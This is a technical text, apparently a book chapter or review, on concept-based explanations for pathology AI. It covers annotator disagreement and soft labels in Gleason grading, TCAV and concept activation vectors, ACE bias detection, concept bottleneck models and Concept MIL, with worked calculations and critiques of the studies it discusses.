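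In the second stage, three pathologists independently annotated each core, on which the area of one pattern was marked. They drew regions inside that area and chose descriptions that explained the pattern. They could write their own text if none fitted, or choose descriptions from another pattern if they disagreed with the grade. The team later matched the free text to the nearest item on the list. It dropped 165 cores that lacked three complete sets of annotations, leaving 1,015 cores annotated by 42 of the 47 pathologists.

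The pathologists agreed well on whether a core contained pattern 3 (κ = 0.784), pattern 4 (0.684) or pattern 5 (0.786). These values are probably higher than they would have been without help, because all three had seen the same suggested grade. Agreement on the concepts was lower and much more varied, as the full figures in Mittmann and colleagues' 2024 preprint show:

| Concept | Gleason pattern | Fleiss' κ |
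|---|---|---|
| Individual, well-formed glands | 3 | 0.710 |
| Solid groups of tumour cells | 5 | 0.549 |
| Poorly formed and fused glands | 4 | 0.532 |
| Cords | 5 | 0.532 |
| Cribriform glands | 4 | 0.431 |
| Comedonecrosis | 5 | 0.347 |
| Glomeruloid glands | 4 | 0.329 |
| Single cells | 5 | 0.180 |
| Compressed or angular glands | 3 | 0.145 |

Pathologists who agree that a core contains a concept may still outline different parts of the core. All three pathologists chose the same Gleason pattern for 61% of the tissue pixels, the same concept for 45% and the same detailed description for 30%.

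### What merging gains and loses

The detailed descriptions were too rare and too inconsistent to train on. Pathologists never used three of the 32, and their agreement on many others was close to chance. The team therefore merged the descriptions into the nine concepts. A model trained on the 32 descriptions, using the method that worked best for the nine concepts, identified Gleason patterns far less accurately.

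Merging makes the explanations less specific. The description "atypical glands fused or grown together into cords or chains", which had a κ of 0.246, became part of "poorly formed and fused glands", which had a κ of 0.532. Pathologists agree on the broader concept more often partly because they no longer have to say which of the two they see. On the borderline biopsy with crowded glands, a model trained on these labels could report "poorly formed and fused glands", but not specifically that the glands had fused.

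Merging also didn't resolve the disagreement over the rarest concepts, which had few related descriptions to merge. For comedonecrosis, single cells, glomeruloid glands and compressed glands, between 88% and 95% of the marked pixels were marked by only one of the three pathologists, so a majority vote would delete nearly all the marks for these concepts.

### Keeping the minority vote

A soft label keeps the split in the pathologists' votes. Suppose two of three pathologists call a region cribriform and one calls it fused. A majority vote gives the target (1, 0), which means "certainly cribriform", while the soft label is (0.67, 0.33).

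During training, a common way to score a prediction p against a target y is cross-entropy, −Σ yⱼ ln pⱼ, where lower is better. Here are the scores for two predictions:

| Prediction (cribriform, fused) | Score against the soft label | Score against the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.40) | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| (0.95, 0.05) | 1.03 | 0.05 |

With the soft label, the model does best by predicting exactly (0.67, 0.33), which scores 0.64. Training heavily penalises near-certainty with the soft label but rewards it with the majority vote. A model trained on majority votes can still learn to be unsure if similar images have different majority labels, but it has to infer this across many images instead of learning it from each one.

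*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), a paper on collective decisions about AI, points out that annotators can also report probabilities directly, so soft labels need not come from counting votes. A pathologist who is 60% sure of "cribriform" would record that figure instead of a yes or no. This would help to distinguish three pathologists who are all unsure from three who are sure but disagree, though it takes more effort from each of them.

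### From concepts to a Gleason pattern

Mittmann and colleagues trained a U-Net, a network that classifies every pixel of an image, on these soft labels. For each pixel, their model, GleasonXAI, predicts the probability of each of the nine concepts and of benign tissue. It then adds up the probabilities of the concepts that belong to each Gleason pattern, so the predicted pattern depends only on the predicted concepts, as in a concept bottleneck model.

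Suppose the model gives a pixel a probability of 0.40 for individual glands, 0.35 for cribriform glands and 0.25 for poorly formed and fused glands. The last two concepts both belong to pattern 4, so their probabilities add up to 0.60 and the pixel is graded as pattern 4. Disagreement over which of the two applies doesn't affect the grade. But the study's maps show only the most likely concept at each pixel, so here they would show individual glands, a pattern 3 concept, and contradict the grade. A display could avoid this by choosing the pattern first and then showing the most likely concept within it.

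The team measured accuracy with the Dice score, which compares the area a model marks with the area pathologists mark:

Dice = 2 × overlap / (model's area + pathologists' area)

If pathologists mark 100 pixels as pattern 4, the model marks 80, and 60 pixels are in both areas, the Dice score is 2 × 60 / (80 + 100) = 0.67. A score of 1 means the areas match exactly, and 0 means they do not overlap. Macro Dice is the average of the scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

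The ordinary Dice score needs a definite answer for every pixel. To train on soft labels, the team replaced the overlap with a sum of products. For each concept, with pᵢ as the predicted probability at pixel i and yᵢ as the share of pathologists who chose it:

Soft Dice = 2 Σ pᵢyᵢ / Σ (pᵢ + yᵢ)

Training raises the average of this quantity over all the concepts.

On about 150 cores kept aside for testing, GleasonXAI identified the Gleason patterns with a Dice score of 0.713, while a model trained with the same formula to predict the patterns directly scored 0.691. Both figures are averages of three training runs. The team highlights this comparison, but the preprint's full results include another model trained directly on the patterns, using soft labels and cross-entropy, which scored 0.736. Together, the results suggest that going through the concepts reduced accuracy little or not at all,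 but they don't establish that it improves accuracy.

The explanations were less accurate than the grades. Scored on the concepts, GleasonXAI had a Dice of 0.643 and a macro Dice of only 0.367. It correctly identified 73.8% of the pixels showing individual glands but 44.4% of those showing poorly formed and fused glands, the concept at the disputed border between patterns 3 and 4. It gave the rarest concepts, including comedonecrosis, some probability but never ranked them first. For 55% of the comedonecrosis pixels, at least one pathologist had also chosen the label for solid groups of tumour cells. Because both concepts belong to pattern 5, the model can get the grade right while its explanation omits a feature linked to worse outcomes.

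The team computed these scores against the majority vote, after leaving out the 14% of tissue pixels on which all three pathologists differed. A model therefore gets no credit for correctly learning that a third of pathologists would say "fused".

### How much did the soft labels help?

Soft labels seem to help most where concepts are rare and votes are split, which is usual for concept labels. When the team trained on the nine concepts with cross-entropy, macro Dice for the Gleason patterns was 0.625 with soft labels and 0.168 with majority votes. Much of that gap arises because cross-entropy works poorly for rare classes. With the Dice-based formulas, the scores were 0.711 and 0.610, and the majority-vote models varied widely from one training run to the next. Pathologists mostly agreed on the Gleason patterns themselves, and when the models learned these directly, soft labels made almost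 no difference (0.733 against 0.722 with cross-entropy).

The team had divided the cores at random, so cores labelled by the same three pathologists could end up in both the training and the test set. A model might then score well by learning that panel's habits. Zafeiriou and colleagues, who also used the pathologists' vote shares as training targets, tested their concept maps only on cores from panels absent from the training set. They report the AUROC, the chance that a spot with the concept scores higher than a spot without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.95 for cords, solid groups and well-formed glands, 0.90 for cribriform glands, and only 0.759 for poorly formed and fused glands. For comedonecrosis it was 0.719, though it was as high as 0.860 when the researchers repeated the training.

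So several concepts carry over from one panel to another, and the weak ones are mostly weak in both studies. Both studies used the same annotated cores, so a second set of labels from other pathologists would be a stronger test.

### Finding out why pathologists disagree

A soft label of (0.67, 0.33) shows that one pathologist disagreed but not why. For the biopsy with crowded glands, the image may not contain enough information to tell whether the glands are fused or cut at an angle. If so, the split reflects ambiguity in the image, and a model that predicts the same split is accurate.

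The same split could arise because one pathologist counts glands as fused when they touch, while the others require a shared wall. A soft label would then train the model on a blend of two definitions, and pathologists could not interpret its output of "33% fused". The team should rewrite the definition and have the images labelled again. One sign of this problem is that some panels agree on a concept and others do not. In the study by Mittmann and colleagues, κ for poorly formed and fused glands ranged from −0.01 in one panel to 0.86 in another. The concept was common, so rarity alone is unlikely to explain the range. But each panel saw different images, and some sets may have been harder.

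Or the dissenting pathologist may have clicked on the wrong item. Software can also introduce such errors. When a pathologist in the study left a region's description blank, the team's software filled in the next description that pathologist had entered. This was a reasonable guess because the pathologists were told to draw the regions first and describe them afterwards, but a wrong guess would enter the soft label as a genuine opinion. Loosely drawn outlines have a similar effect. In 65% of the pixels where all three pathologists chose differently, one of them had left the pixel as benign tissue, which suggests that many of these conflicts were about where a region ended.

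Teams can catch careless work by showing each pathologist some images twice and checking whether the answers match. They can also use statistical methods such as Dawid–Skene, which estimates how reliable each annotator is from the pattern of agreement and gives more weight to the reliable ones. However, it may also discount a specialist who correctly sees something the others miss. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compares Dawid–Skene with other such methods on chest X-rays.

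Majority voting handles an isolated slip well, because the other two votes outweigh it, but it doesn't fix a vague definition and it hides real ambiguity. Adjudication, in which a senior expert settles disputes, is more flexible. For *Automatic Recognition and Prognostic Prediction of Colorectal Liver Metastases*, two pathologists annotated every image and a third, more senior one decided where they disagreed. This concentrates expert time on the difficult images, but the final label for each of those images is one person's opinion. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical text, observes that people often treat adjudication as final and do it only once. In that study, a second adjudicator also reviewed some of the material to see whether the two agreed.

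An adjudicator is most useful when they have evidence that the first annotators lacked. For example, the next slice from the tissue block might show that the crowded glands are separate. That answer belongs in the test data, where the team needs to know what was really there. It may not belong in the training data of a model that is given only one slice, because the model would learn to give a firm answer that the image doesn't support. The soft label better describes what a pathologist can tell from that slice.

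To use different methods for different purposes, a team needs to store each pathologist's original answer, not only the final label. It can then compute a majority vote or a soft label from those answers at any time, and ask the pathologists who disagreed what they saw.

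## Testing whether a trained model uses a concept

Developers can also use labelled images to examine a model trained only on diagnoses. Suppose a hospital's model reports only a Gleason pattern, and the pathologists want to know whether fused glands make the model more likely to report pattern 4. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known way to find out, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. TCAV requires access to the model's internal workings but no retraining, and 30 example images per concept were enough in one of the team's tests on photographs.

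### The test step by step

For fused glands, the test would go like this:

1. Collect patches that show fused glands and patches that do not.
2. Run both sets through the model and record their embeddings at one layer. A network processes an image in a series of layers, each of which produces its own list of numbers, so the developer has to choose one.
3. Fit a linear classifier, which finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of embeddings.
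4. Take the vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the fused glands. This is the concept activation vector (CAV), v.
5. For each image that belongs to pattern 4, compute how the model's score for pattern 4 changes as the embedding moves a tiny distance along v.
6. Report the share of images for which the score rises.

If f(x) is the embedding of image x and h is the part of the model that turns the embedding into a score for pattern 4, the quantity in step 5 is a directional derivative, called the sensitivity:

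S(x) = lim (ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h lists how quickly the score changes with each number in the embedding. An embedding of just two numbers is enough for an example. With a gradient of (0.6, −0.2) and a CAV of (0.8, 0.6):

S = 0.6 × 0.8 + (−0.2) × 0.6 = 0.48 − 0.12 = 0.36

This is positive, so a small step towards "fused" raises the score for pattern 4. For another image, the gradient might be (0.1, −0.5). The sensitivity would then be −0.22, and the same step would lower the score. The final result counts the positive cases:

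TCAV score = (number of images with S > 0) / (number of images)

If 78 of 100 pattern 4 images have a positive sensitivity, the TCAV score is 0.78.

A sensitivity of 0.0001 counts as much toward this number as one of 0.36, so the number does not mean that fused glands account for 78% of the grade. Each sensitivity describes how the model's output would change if an image's embedding looked more like those of fused glands, so the number also does not mean that 78 images contain fused glands. If the biopsy with crowded glands had a positive sensitivity, the pathologist could conclude that the model treats fusion as evidence for pattern 4, but not that it had detected fusion in that biopsy.

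### Comparing the score with chance

A classifier will find some boundary between any two sets of images, even two random ones, so every test produces a vector and a score. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues therefore repeat the test, typically 500 times, with a different random set of counterexamples each time. They use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. Other researchers also train vectors on pairs of random image sets and compare the concept's scores with the scores from those vectors.

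Random vectors should average about 0.5, because reversing a vector turns a score of 0.78 into 0.22 and a random vector is equally likely to point either way. But a single random vector can score far from 0.5. This is most extreme when a developer adds one linear layer to a foundation model's embeddings. The gradient is then the same for every image, so almost any vector, even a meaningless one, scores exactly 0 or 1.

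With many repetitions, a t-test can also detect effects too small to matter. If the scores from 500 runs average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average is more than three standard errors from 0.5, even though the concept has almost no consistent influence. Studies should therefore report the size of the score as well as its significance.

To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the images. They varied how often the captions were correct, then tested each network on photographs without captions. A network that still did well must have been using the picture. The TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" closely matched these results. When 50 people looked at heatmaps for some of the same networks, they correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was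 more important only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. However, captions and pictures are much easier to separate than two growth patterns in a tumour.

The team also tested a model that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Aneurysms had a fairly high score for mild disease, although doctors associate them with a more severe grade. The model often rated mild cases as moderate, so the score helped identify a plausible cause of this error.

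### Concepts that pathologists can measure

When a concept is an amount, such as the size of the nuclei, sorting images into two groups discards information. In *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018) replaced the classifier with a linear regression that finds the vector v for which v · f(x) best predicts a measurement, such as average nuclear area. The sensitivity is again the gradient multiplied by v, but it now describes how the model's output changes as the nuclei get larger.

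They also proposed a relevance score that takes account of the size of the sensitivities:

Br = R² × (μ / σ)

R² is the share of the variation in the measurement that the regression explains, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the sensitivities across the test images. If R² is 0.8, μ is 0.03 and σ is 0.06, Br is 0.4. The score is near zero if the embedding barely reflects the concept or if the sensitivities vary widely from image to image. The researchers divided all the scores by the largest absolute value so that they lie between −1 and 1.

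The researchers tested this on a network that distinguishes tumour from normal tissue in patches of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. The network was trained on more than 40,000 patches and was about 92% accurate. The concepts came from 300 patches of breast tissue in which other people had already outlined the nuclei. The researchers used the outlines to compute the area of the nuclei, two measures of shape and three of texture.

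Two measures of nuclear texture stood out. "Contrast", which is high when neighbouring pixels differ sharply in brightness, had a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25, so it pushed the network towards "tumour". "Correlation", which is high when the brightness of neighbouring pixels is closely related, had a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of −1, so it pushed the network strongly towards "normal". The researchers connect these results to the unusually dark nuclei that pathologists look for when they grade breast cancer. The −1 means only that correlation had the strongest effect of the six concepts tested. Adding a seventh concept with a stronger effect would have shrunk the Br scores of all six.

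The relevance score (Br) also helped to show that the vector for one shape measure, the Euler number (separate pieces minus holes), was meaningless. Its R² was unstable and averaged almost zero. Across 30 repetitions, the vector's TCAV scores still differed from chance (p = 0.01), but its Br scores did not (p = 1.0).

R² is a useful safeguard only if developers measure it on patches they did not use to fit the regression. When an embedding contains more numbers than there are patches, as it often does, a regression can fit any measurements perfectly, even random ones. The study also cannot show that texture itself mattered. Contrast had the highest simple correlation with the network's output (0.41), but another nuclear feature that varies with texture could have produced the same result.

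### Letting software propose the concepts

Automated concept-based explanation (ACE) cuts images into segments of several sizes, groups segments with similar embeddings and runs TCAV on each group. As in the colorectal cancer study, pathologists still have to name the groups.

To see whether ACE can expose a faulty model, Sauter, Lodde and colleagues (2022), in *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology*, deliberately planted biases in models that classify slides of skin tissue:

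| Bias | How the team planted it | What ACE found |
|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced classes | Halved the chance of selecting a tumour patch during training | Four of five concepts favoured "non-cancerous"; without the bias, all the concepts favoured "cancerous" |
| Missing tissue | Left out slides containing reticular dermis, a deep layer of the skin | Five concepts favoured "non-cancerous" and one "cancerous"; some of the five showed collagen from the missing layer |
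| Mark on the image | Drew a red square in the corner of every cancer patch | One concept consisted of segments with the red square |
| Different slide preparation | Took melanomas from one collection and other skin cancers from another, without adjusting the colours | The only significant concept came entirely from one collection and had no common cell shape or texture |

The red square was the clearest success, because it was obviously unrelated to cancer. The model's perfect accuracy on the test images did not reveal the problem. The team left out a fifth bias, in which the label depended on the tissue at the centre of the patch, because ACE crops the segments and so removes their location. Heatmaps are better suited to detecting biases that depend on location.

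The evidence for the other biases is less direct. The team confirmed the difference in slide preparation by listing where the segments came from, but all the melanomas came from one collection, so a real melanoma feature would have produced the same list. For the unbalanced classes, AUROC fell from 0.875 to 0.625, but the team had 60 slides of that cancer and held out a sixth for testing, so both AUROC figures are based on about ten slides of it.

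Sauter and colleagues had expected concepts to be more intuitive than heatmaps, but found the bar charts of TCAV scores clinically abstract. A bar labelled "striped" is easy to understand for a photograph of a zebra, but for tissue the reader has to examine a group of small segments, work out what they show and decide whether it is a sensible reason for the diagnosis. The charts for unbalanced classes and missing tissue also looked so similar that a reader could not tell which fault was present. Pathologists recognise this kind of cancer by the features that are present and have no matching list of features that prove its absence, so a chart full of reasons for "non-cancerous" does not resemble their own reasoning. These are the team's impressions, since it did not test the charts on other clinicians.

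The bars may also make the scores look more precise than they are. One concept averaged 0.91 over 100 runs with a standard deviation of 0.29, almost exactly what would result if 91 runs had scored 1 and nine had scored 0. In that case, 0.91 would measure how often the vector pointed the same way, not how strongly the concept affected the model.

ACE can also introduce errors. It places each segment on a grey background, and the team's models initially responded to the segment's outline instead of the tissue inside it. Training the models on images with random grey patches fixed the problem, but a hospital cannot do that to a model it has bought. The user also has to choose the number of groups. Too many produced duplicate groups, and too few mixed different features together.

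### Image segments and clinical concepts

*Explain Any Pathological Concept* (Xu, Hou and Chen, 2025) describes software that outlines cells, larger units and whole regions. The software then estimates how much each outlined segment contributes to a foundation model's classification of adenomas, which are benign tumours of glandular tissue.

The contributions are Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a result among several contributors. Suppose a model's output is 0.2 with two segments hidden, 0.5 with only segment A visible, 0.3 with only B visible and 0.9 with both. Revealing A adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, an average of 0.45. B's average is 0.25, and the two averages add up to the whole increase of 0.7. With many segments, there are too many orders to try them all, so the method samples some of them. It also uses a simpler model trained to imitate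 the foundation model, so the accuracy of the values depends on how closely the two models match.

The conference published the comments of the paper's three reviewers. One objected that the paper did not explain pathological concepts at all. Clinicians use the term for features such as abnormal nuclei, dividing cells or necrosis, but the method treats any outlined cell or region as a concept. Xu and colleagues replied that they meant "visual concepts", or meaningful parts of an image, and promised to explore more clinical ones. That reviewer still recommended rejection, but the other two recommended acceptance.

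Outlines that follow real glands and cells are easier to read than a blurred heatmap, but both show only where the important tissue is. ACE also groups similar segments for a pathologist to name.

### Vectors that capture more than one concept

Even a vector trained on carefully labelled images may represent something other than its label. In the prostate outlines discussed earlier, cords, solid groups and comedonecrosis often occurred together. A vector for cords could easily partly represent the other two, and a high score would not show which of the three the model used.

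*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with artificial images of coloured shapes. In one set, only triangles could be red. A model was trained to find striped triangles, a task that did not require colour, and it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained them. Yet "red" received a high TCAV score because its vector was entangled with the vector for "triangle".

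Developers can check whether two concept vectors overlap by computing their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If "cords" and "solid groups" have a similarity of 0.9, their TCAV scores do not provide separate evidence. A team can then train a relative vector, which separates images of cords directly from images of solid groups. It can also sort new images by their similarity to the vector and ask a pathologist what changes from one end of the ranking to the other. Some image-search tools have turned this idea into sliders.

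The quickest check is to look at the images that score highest for a concept. The 2025 paper *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* used a vision-language model to score patches against written concepts, and reported that patches of fat cells scored highly for "fibrous tissue". A pathologist reviewed five high-scoring patches for each concept. Five patches are enough to expose a gross mismatch like this one, but too few to reveal less typical variants like those among the tumour–fat patches.

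Even when the labels are right, the classifier's vector may not be the direction in which the concept changes the embedding, because the classifier is trained only to separate the two sets of images. Suppose fused glands raise only the first of two embedding numbers, so the true direction is (1, 0), while darker staining raises both. The classifier can separate the images better by subtracting some of the second number, which cancels out the staining. If the two numbers vary equally within each set and have a correlation of 0.8, the best separating vector is proportional to (1, −0.8). For an image with a gradient of (0.5, 1), the true direction gives a sensitivity of 0.5, but the classifier's vector gives 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so TCAV would show fused glands lowering the score when they actually raise it.

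Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, recommend a simpler vector that avoids this problem:

v = (average embedding with the concept) − (average embedding without it)

In one study, researchers planted known features in skin photographs and hand X-rays, and also used artificial images of birds. In every layer they compared, the classifier's vector was farther from the true direction than an alternative vector, although it separated the images better. High classifier accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a correct vector.

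Subtracting averages does not help if the two sets differ in some other way. If most patches with fused glands come from dark slides, the difference will include darkness. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that a vector for an unwanted feature is clean only if the images with the feature and the images without it are both representative of the class in other respects. For fused glands, this means matching the two sets for Gleason pattern, hospital and how crowded the glands are.

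### Scores that depend on the layer and the examples

The result can depend on which layer a developer tests. In one of Nicolson and colleagues' experiments, the same shape appeared to raise a class score in one layer and lower it in the next, even though the classifiers were more than 93% accurate in both. Half the layers showed a positive effect and half a negative one in 5.5% of the cases with artificial images and 2.1% of those with photographs. Such contradictions are uncommon, but a developer can detect them only by testing several layers.

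A concept vector depends as much on the images without the concept as on those with it. Nicolson and colleagues trained vectors for features that dermatologists look for in photographs of moles. With random images as the counterexamples, the classifiers were only 50% to 65% accurate. Using images that experts had labelled "absent" raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%, but concepts with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, then often had the most similar vectors. The researchers suspected this was because the opposite concepts shared the same counterexamples.

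They concluded that neither set of vectors could produce meaningful scores. Yet someone who looked only at the scores would probably have accepted them, because many agreed across layers and irregular features counted towards melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect.

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) showed in *Concept activation vectors* that someone could deliberately distort the vector by choosing certain counterexamples. A report of a TCAV score should therefore describe both the concept images and the counterexamples, and developers should repeat the test with different counterexamples.

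Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that the same test could give a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next because it used different random images. They proved that the variance of the vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images, and confirmed this on images, text and tables. But the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling as N grew. For some images, the sensitivity is almost zero, so a tiny change in the vector can flip the sign of the sensitivity and change the count.

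Their solution is to divide the random images into several groups, train a vector with each and average the scores. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, argue for using all the images to train one vector and changing how the sensitivities are counted. Instead of counting each image as 0 or 1, their method gives it a value between the two:

Φ(S / τ)

Here τ is how much S would typically vary if the developer drew new example images, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An image with an S of 0.36 and a τ of 0.18 counts as 0.98, while one with an S of 0.02 and a τ of 0.10 counts as only 0.58. Under the team's assumptions, each value is the probability that the concept direction actually raises the score for that image. Another setting of the method gives the same average as Wenkmann and Garreau's approach, with about a third less variance.

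The smoother count seems better where developers can estimate τ, because it shows which images are borderline. But both methods account only for random variation. A vector that mixes fused glands with dark staining will still give a very stable score if every run uses images with the same flaw.

### Concepts that the model encodes but does not use

A foundation model's embeddings contain information about many features that are irrelevant to a given diagnosis. If a classifier can separate a layer's activations for patches with and without inflammation, the layer encodes inflammation, but later layers may not use it. For example, a CAV of (0.8, 0.6) and a gradient of (0.6, −0.8) give a sensitivity of zero, however accurate the classifier is. Developers should therefore report the classifier's accuracy and the sensitivity separately.

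Sensitivity is still indirect evidence, because it describes an infinitesimal change to a list of numbers, and no real tissue may correspond to that change. A stronger test removes the concept and measures what happens to the output. In the embedding, a developer can subtract the part that lies along a unit-length v:

f′ = f − (f · v)v

Removing the component of f = (2, 1) along v = (0.8, 0.6) leaves (0.24, −0.32), which is perpendicular to v. If removing the direction for fused glands changes the model's grade much more often than removing random directions does, the model probably depends on whatever that direction represents.

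Developers can also alter the image itself. Innani and colleagues recommend blurring an area or filling it in with neighbouring tissue rather than covering it with black or another solid colour, because the model may react to the unnatural block. To test whether a model uses gland fusion, a developer could edit the fused glands this way and compare the effect with that of same-sized edits elsewhere. Because slides often contain redundant evidence, a small effect would not prove that the model ignores fusion. Models built on concepts from the start avoid some of this uncertainty because they compute their predictions from the concepts.

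### Staining differences that look like a concept

Hospitals stain and scan slides in different ways, which affects the entire image. If a specialist centre supplies most of the patches with fused glands and a general hospital supplies most of those without, the classifier can separate the two groups by colour alone. Its accuracy would be high, and the TCAV score could be too if the grading model had also learned to associate the centre's colours with aggressive cancer.

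The best protection is to have every hospital contribute patches both with and without the concept. Developers can then train the vector on patches from some hospitals and check whether it still detects fused glands in patches from another. They can also train a second vector to distinguish the hospitals and compute its cosine similarity with the first. Innani and colleagues found that studies of explanation methods rarely test whether their results hold across hospitals, scanners and stains.

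Another check is to adjust all the images to a common colour range and repeat the whole test. If the score for fused glands stays near 0.78, colour is unlikely to explain it. If it drops to about 0.5, the original vector was probably measuring the stain. Colour adjustment does not remove differences in focus, slice thickness or tissue preservation, so a stable score should still be checked on slides from a hospital that supplied none of the examples.

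## Building a model that decides through concepts

Tests on a finished model give only indirect evidence that it uses a concept. Developers can instead build a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a set of concepts and then computes its diagnosis from those predictions. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea for modern neural networks, using knee X-rays and photographs of birds. The Gleason model that adds up concept probabilities for each pattern has the same design.

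### From concept scores to a diagnosis

A neural network g, the concept detector, converts an image x into a list of concept scores. A second function f, usually much simpler, converts those scores into the prediction:

ŷ = f(g(x))

Suppose f estimates the probability that a patch shows Gleason pattern 4. It multiplies each of three concept scores by a weight and adds the results to a fixed number called the bias, which is −1 here:

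| Concept | Weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cribriform glands | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.80 |
| Poorly formed glands | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| Well-formed glands | −2.5 | 0.1 | −0.25 |

The total is 1.80 + 0.30 − 0.25 − 1 = 0.85, and the logistic function turns it into a probability:

1 / (1 + e^(−0.85)) = 0.70

A pathologist can see from the table that the model favours pattern 4 mainly because of cribriform glands. If the apparent openings turn out to be tears in the tissue, the pathologist can change the cribriform score from 0.9 to 0.1. The total then falls to −0.75 and the probability to 0.32.

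Pathologists cannot correct a heatmap in this way. It only displays a result, so recolouring a patch leaves the prediction unchanged. Hiding the patch from the model would remove the supposed cribriform glands, but also everything else in the patch. Koh and colleagues point out that concept vectors found in a finished model have a similar limit, because it is unclear how to edit the model's internal numbers so that only one concept changes.

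Correcting one score does not change the others. If the glands are poorly formed instead of cribriform, the pathologist also has to raise the score for poorly formed glands. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 would bring the probability back up to 0.54.

### Training the two parts

Developers can train the detector and the final function in three ways:

- **Independent:** They train the detector on concept labels and, separately, train f on the true concept values.
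- **Sequential:** They train the detector first, then train f on the detector's predictions.
- **Joint:** They train both at once to minimise the error in the diagnosis plus λ times the error in the concepts, where λ sets how much the concepts matter.

Koh and colleagues compared all three training methods on 36,369 knee X-rays. The models predicted ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, then graded the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.418 for joint and sequential training, 0.435 for independent training and 0.441 for a standard model without concepts. With about a quarter of the data, the sequential model did about as well as the standard model with all of it. On the bird photographs, however, the best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9% and the standard model 17.5%.

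Replacing two of the predicted concepts with their recorded values cut the error on the X-rays from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The corrections in this simulation came from the dataset, so the result does not show how often a busy radiologist would notice a wrong score or correct it properly.

The training method also affected how well corrections worked. The independent model did slightly worse than the others without corrections but best when all ten concepts were corrected, because its final function had been trained on true concept values. In joint training with λ at only 0.01, correcting the concepts slightly increased the error because the scores no longer matched the named concepts closely enough.

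### Concept scores from text

To avoid labelling concepts by hand, many newer models score them with a vision-language model. The score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a patch and a phrase such as "cribriform glands". If the patch embedding is (0.6, 0.8) and the phrase embedding is (0.8, 0.6), both of length 1, the score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96.

This score is not a 96% probability that the glands are cribriform. Some phrases may score high on nearly every patch, so a pathologist who wants to correct a score needs to know which values are typical when the concept is present and when it is absent. Koh and colleagues had a similar problem with the raw scores of their bird models. They replaced a wrong score with the 95th percentile of the training scores if the concept was present, or the 5th if it was absent.

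### Concept MIL

*Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* applies text-derived scores to whole-slide images. Its model, Concept MIL, works in five steps:

1. CONCH, a vision-language model trained on pathology images and text, converts each patch into an embedding of 512 numbers.
2. GPT-4o proposes a list of concepts for the task, and a pathologist revises it.
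3. CONCH compares each patch with each concept on the list.
4. An ordinary attention-based model, the image branch, selects the 20 patches with the highest attention.
5. The concept branch computes the diagnosis from a weighted sum of the concept scores of those 20 patches.

The contribution of concept c to the result is

κ_c = w_c β_c Σⱼ f_jc

Here f_jc is the score of concept c in patch j, and w_c is a fixed weight. A small attention network recalculates the factor β_c for each slide. Together with the bias, the contributions add up exactly to the model's total, but the reasons a concept counts more on one slide than on another are again inside a network.

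The team tested the model on Camelyon16, a collection of lymph nodes to which breast cancer may have spread, and PANDA, a collection of prostate biopsies. On both, the model only had to distinguish tumour from normal tissue, so the PANDA results do not show whether it can distinguish pattern 3 from pattern 4.

| Version | Camelyon16 accuracy | Camelyon16 AUROC | PANDA accuracy | PANDA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
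| Concept MIL | 0.898 | 0.916 | 0.927 | 0.977 |
| Image branch trained alone | 0.938 | 0.970 | 0.937 | 0.979 |
| Concept branch trained alone | 0.623 | 0.688 | 0.900 | 0.955 |

Concept MIL performed about as well as several standard models. But on Camelyon16 the concepts were of little use until the image branch, which does not use concepts, had chosen the patches. A pathologist can therefore use the concepts to see how the model weighed the 20 chosen patches, but not why it left out the thousands of others.

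On average, 87.1% of the selected patches on Camelyon16 lay inside the tumour, the best result among the models compared. On PANDA the figure was 85.3%, the second best. These results are evidence that the image branch selects relevant regions, but they do not test the concepts.

For that, the team asked three pathologists to examine 20 slides, four of which the model had misclassified. The pathologists saw the model's diagnosis, its 20 patches and the full list of concepts, and chose the five concepts that mattered most. The study measured how many of the five matched the model's own top five:

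| | Camelyon16 | PANDA |
|---|---|---|
| Model and each pathologist | 0.38, 0.55, 0.53 | 0.25, 0.45, 0.38 |
| Pairs of pathologists | 0.60, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.48, 0.48, 0.50 |

The study concludes that the model's concepts align with those of pathologists, but the lists of concepts were short enough that some agreement would be expected by chance. The PANDA list had 14 concepts, so two people who each picked five at random would share 5/14, or 0.36, of their choices on average. The model's average agreement with the pathologists was also 0.36. On Camelyon16, with 13 concepts, it was 0.49, compared with 0.38 by chance. The lists also included "tumor cells" and "neoplastic cells", which come close to restating the diagnosis.

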